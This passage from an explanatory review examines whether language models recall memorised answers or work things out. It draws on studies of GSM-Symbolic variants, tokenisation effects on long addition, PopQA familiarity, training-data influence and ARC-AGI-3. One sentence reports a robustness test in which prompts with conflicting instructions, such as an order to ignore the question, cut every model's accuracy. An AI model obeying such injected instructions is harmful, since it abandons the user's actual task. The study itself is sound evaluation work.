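Some of the small drops may not be real. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models with a statistical method that allows for differences in difficulty between the 100 templates, and only eight showed a significant change. The variants also contain larger numbers than the originals, and when the researchers corrected for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight. For two models, Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B,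 they found no better explanation than patterns learned in training. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results would not be significant under the assumptions of an earlier critique.

Stronger models already score so high on the test that it can show little difference. *Adaptive Coopetition* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o each solve about 90% of the GSM-Symbolic problems, with similar results on GSM8K. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) expands the same 100 original problems into 4,473 tests. The stronger of the four models tested, which included o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, performed well on paraphrases, typing errors and changes of format. Every model fell below 80% of its normal accuracy when the prompt also contained conflicting instructions, such as an order to ignore the question.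 A model could have this weakness whether it normally recalls its answers or works them out.

### What a drop in accuracy can mean

A simple calculation shows why the size of a drop is a poor measure of recall. Suppose that a model recalls the answer to a share $r$ of the familiar problems, and solves any other problem with probability $s$ by using a general skill. If the altered problems make recall useless but are otherwise equally hard, then

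$$\text{familiar} = r + (1-r)s, \qquad \text{altered} = s, \qquad \text{drop} = r(1-s).$$

If $r$ is 0.5, a weak model with $s = 0.2$ scores 60% on the familiar problems and 20% on the altered ones, a drop of 40 points. A strong model with $s = 0.9$ recalls just as many answers but scores 95% and 90%, a drop of five points. GPT-4o could therefore have recalled many answers even though its scores on the two sets of maths problems are nearly identical.

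Accuracy can also drop without any recall being involved, if the general skill works less well on the altered version. The longer sums in base 9 are one possible case. Another is text that the model splits into awkward tokens. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked leading models from 2024 and 2025 to add two numbers of up to 100 digits. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer, except in a version of Gemini that could run code. GPT-5 was noticeably better when the number of digits was a multiple of three. Its tokeniser splits numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so other lengths leave one or two digits at the end.

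A random number with 60 digits is hardly more familiar than one with 61, so familiarity cannot explain this pattern. Many of GPT-5's errors came from misaligning the two numbers, as if one had been shifted by a few places. Symbolised prompts could cause similar errors, because a tokeniser may treat `#$` as one token or two, and may join part of it to the space before it. Researchers could reduce this risk by choosing symbols that have the same number of tokens as the words they replace.

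Under the hypothesis, accuracy need not drop on altered tasks, because a model that combines stored knowledge with copying well on unfamiliar prompts could be perfectly accurate on both versions. With all its heads in place, Llama3-8B almost always chose the right symbol in the names task. High accuracy on altered tasks is therefore consistent with the hypothesis, but it is not evidence of copying, since a model that adds correctly in base 9 may have learned the procedure in training.

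### Measuring how familiar a question is

Most of these studies assume that the altered version is rarer in the training data. Mallen and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, instead measured familiarity by the monthly views of a subject's Wikipedia page. They built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions on 16 kinds of fact, such as who directed a film, that includes many obscure subjects. Merullo and colleagues later tested their edited model on PopQA.

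For almost every kind of fact, the ten models tested recalled more about popular subjects. The correlation between a subject's popularity (on a logarithmic scale) and a correct answer was about 0.4 for the largest GPT-3 model and 0.1 for the much smaller GPT-Neo-1.3B. Larger models improved mainly on popular subjects. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, GPT-Neo models with 6 and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and GPT-3 scored only 19%.

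One exception was questions about a subject's country, which models often answered correctly even when the subject was obscure, probably because a name can suggest the country. A correct answer to a question without supporting text is therefore not always a recalled fact.

The researchers then added a Wikipedia passage to each prompt. With these passages, a GPT-Neo model with only 2.7 billion parameters did better than unaided GPT-3 on the 4,000 least popular questions. On questions about popular subjects, the passage sometimes misled large models and made their answers worse. Models can therefore use the prompt to make up for facts they have not stored, much as the hypothesis suggests. But questions about obscure films have the same form as those about famous ones. The difference is whether the model's weights contain the answer, so the result fits an explanation based on the need to copy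 at least as well as one based on unfamiliarity.

Page views are only a rough guide to what was in the training data, but when that data is public, researchers can search it directly. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues did this for the Pythia models in their 2024 paper *Generalization v.s. Memorization*. They counted how often related phrases from a question and its answer occur together in the training text, then compared these counts with the probabilities that the models gave their answers. The correlation was strongest for factual questions, and it grew stronger in larger models. On translation and reasoning tasks, larger models produced output that was less like the training text.

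Finding a matching phrase does not show that the model learned anything from it. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues therefore estimated how much individual training documents had influenced a model's answers. They studied two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and a sample of 2.5 billion tokens from their training data. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and these documents were mostly different for each question. For simple maths questions, the influential documents rarely contained the answer. The same documents tended to influence the answers to many questions of the same type, and they often showed how to solve such a problem with a formula or code.

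A model can learn that Budapest is the capital of Hungary only if some of its training text states or implies it, because nobody can work that out from the capitals of other countries. But a model can learn how to calculate the slope of a line through two points from examples with other points, then apply the method to a pair that has never appeared together in any text.

This also means that models use more than memorised facts on familiar prompts. A model that solves a routine maths problem may have stored the method but no part of the answer, which fits the earlier finding that Llama2-70B needs its induction heads even for ordinary GSM8K problems.

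### Newer models on altered facts and new puzzles

Some models released in 2026 still have difficulty with altered facts, mostly when a task has several steps. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) gave models tables in which some entries contradicted well-known facts. When GPT-5.4-Mini only had to look up one entry, it was equally accurate with true and altered tables, and copying a single value seems to work well with both. On the hardest, multi-step questions, its accuracy fell from 77.0% with true tables to 58.1% with altered ones. One possible reason is that a model that misreads a true table can still answer correctly from stored knowledge, but that knowledge can lead it to a wrong answer when the table is altered.

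*The Illusion of What If* (2026) tested six leading models on open-ended questions about the consequences of imaginary changes to the world. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did best, but all six were far from perfect. The test had no equivalent questions about the real world, so it is unclear how much of the difficulty came from the imaginary premises.

During 2026, the leading models became much better at one test designed to be new to them. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that come without instructions, so a model has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, the foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that people could solve every puzzle and the best models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But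 Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes these results from ARC Prize, which verified the 100%. Memorised answers could not explain the rise with either setup if the puzzles were really new to the model.

How current models handle familiar and altered tasks is unknown. The studies that removed or traced attention heads used open models, mostly with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the largest had about 70 billion. Many of those models also had to answer immediately, while current models can write out long chains of reasoning first. What a model writes about a puzzle then becomes part of its own prompt. Copying heads may therefore matter even more in current models than in the smaller ones, on both familiar and new tasks.
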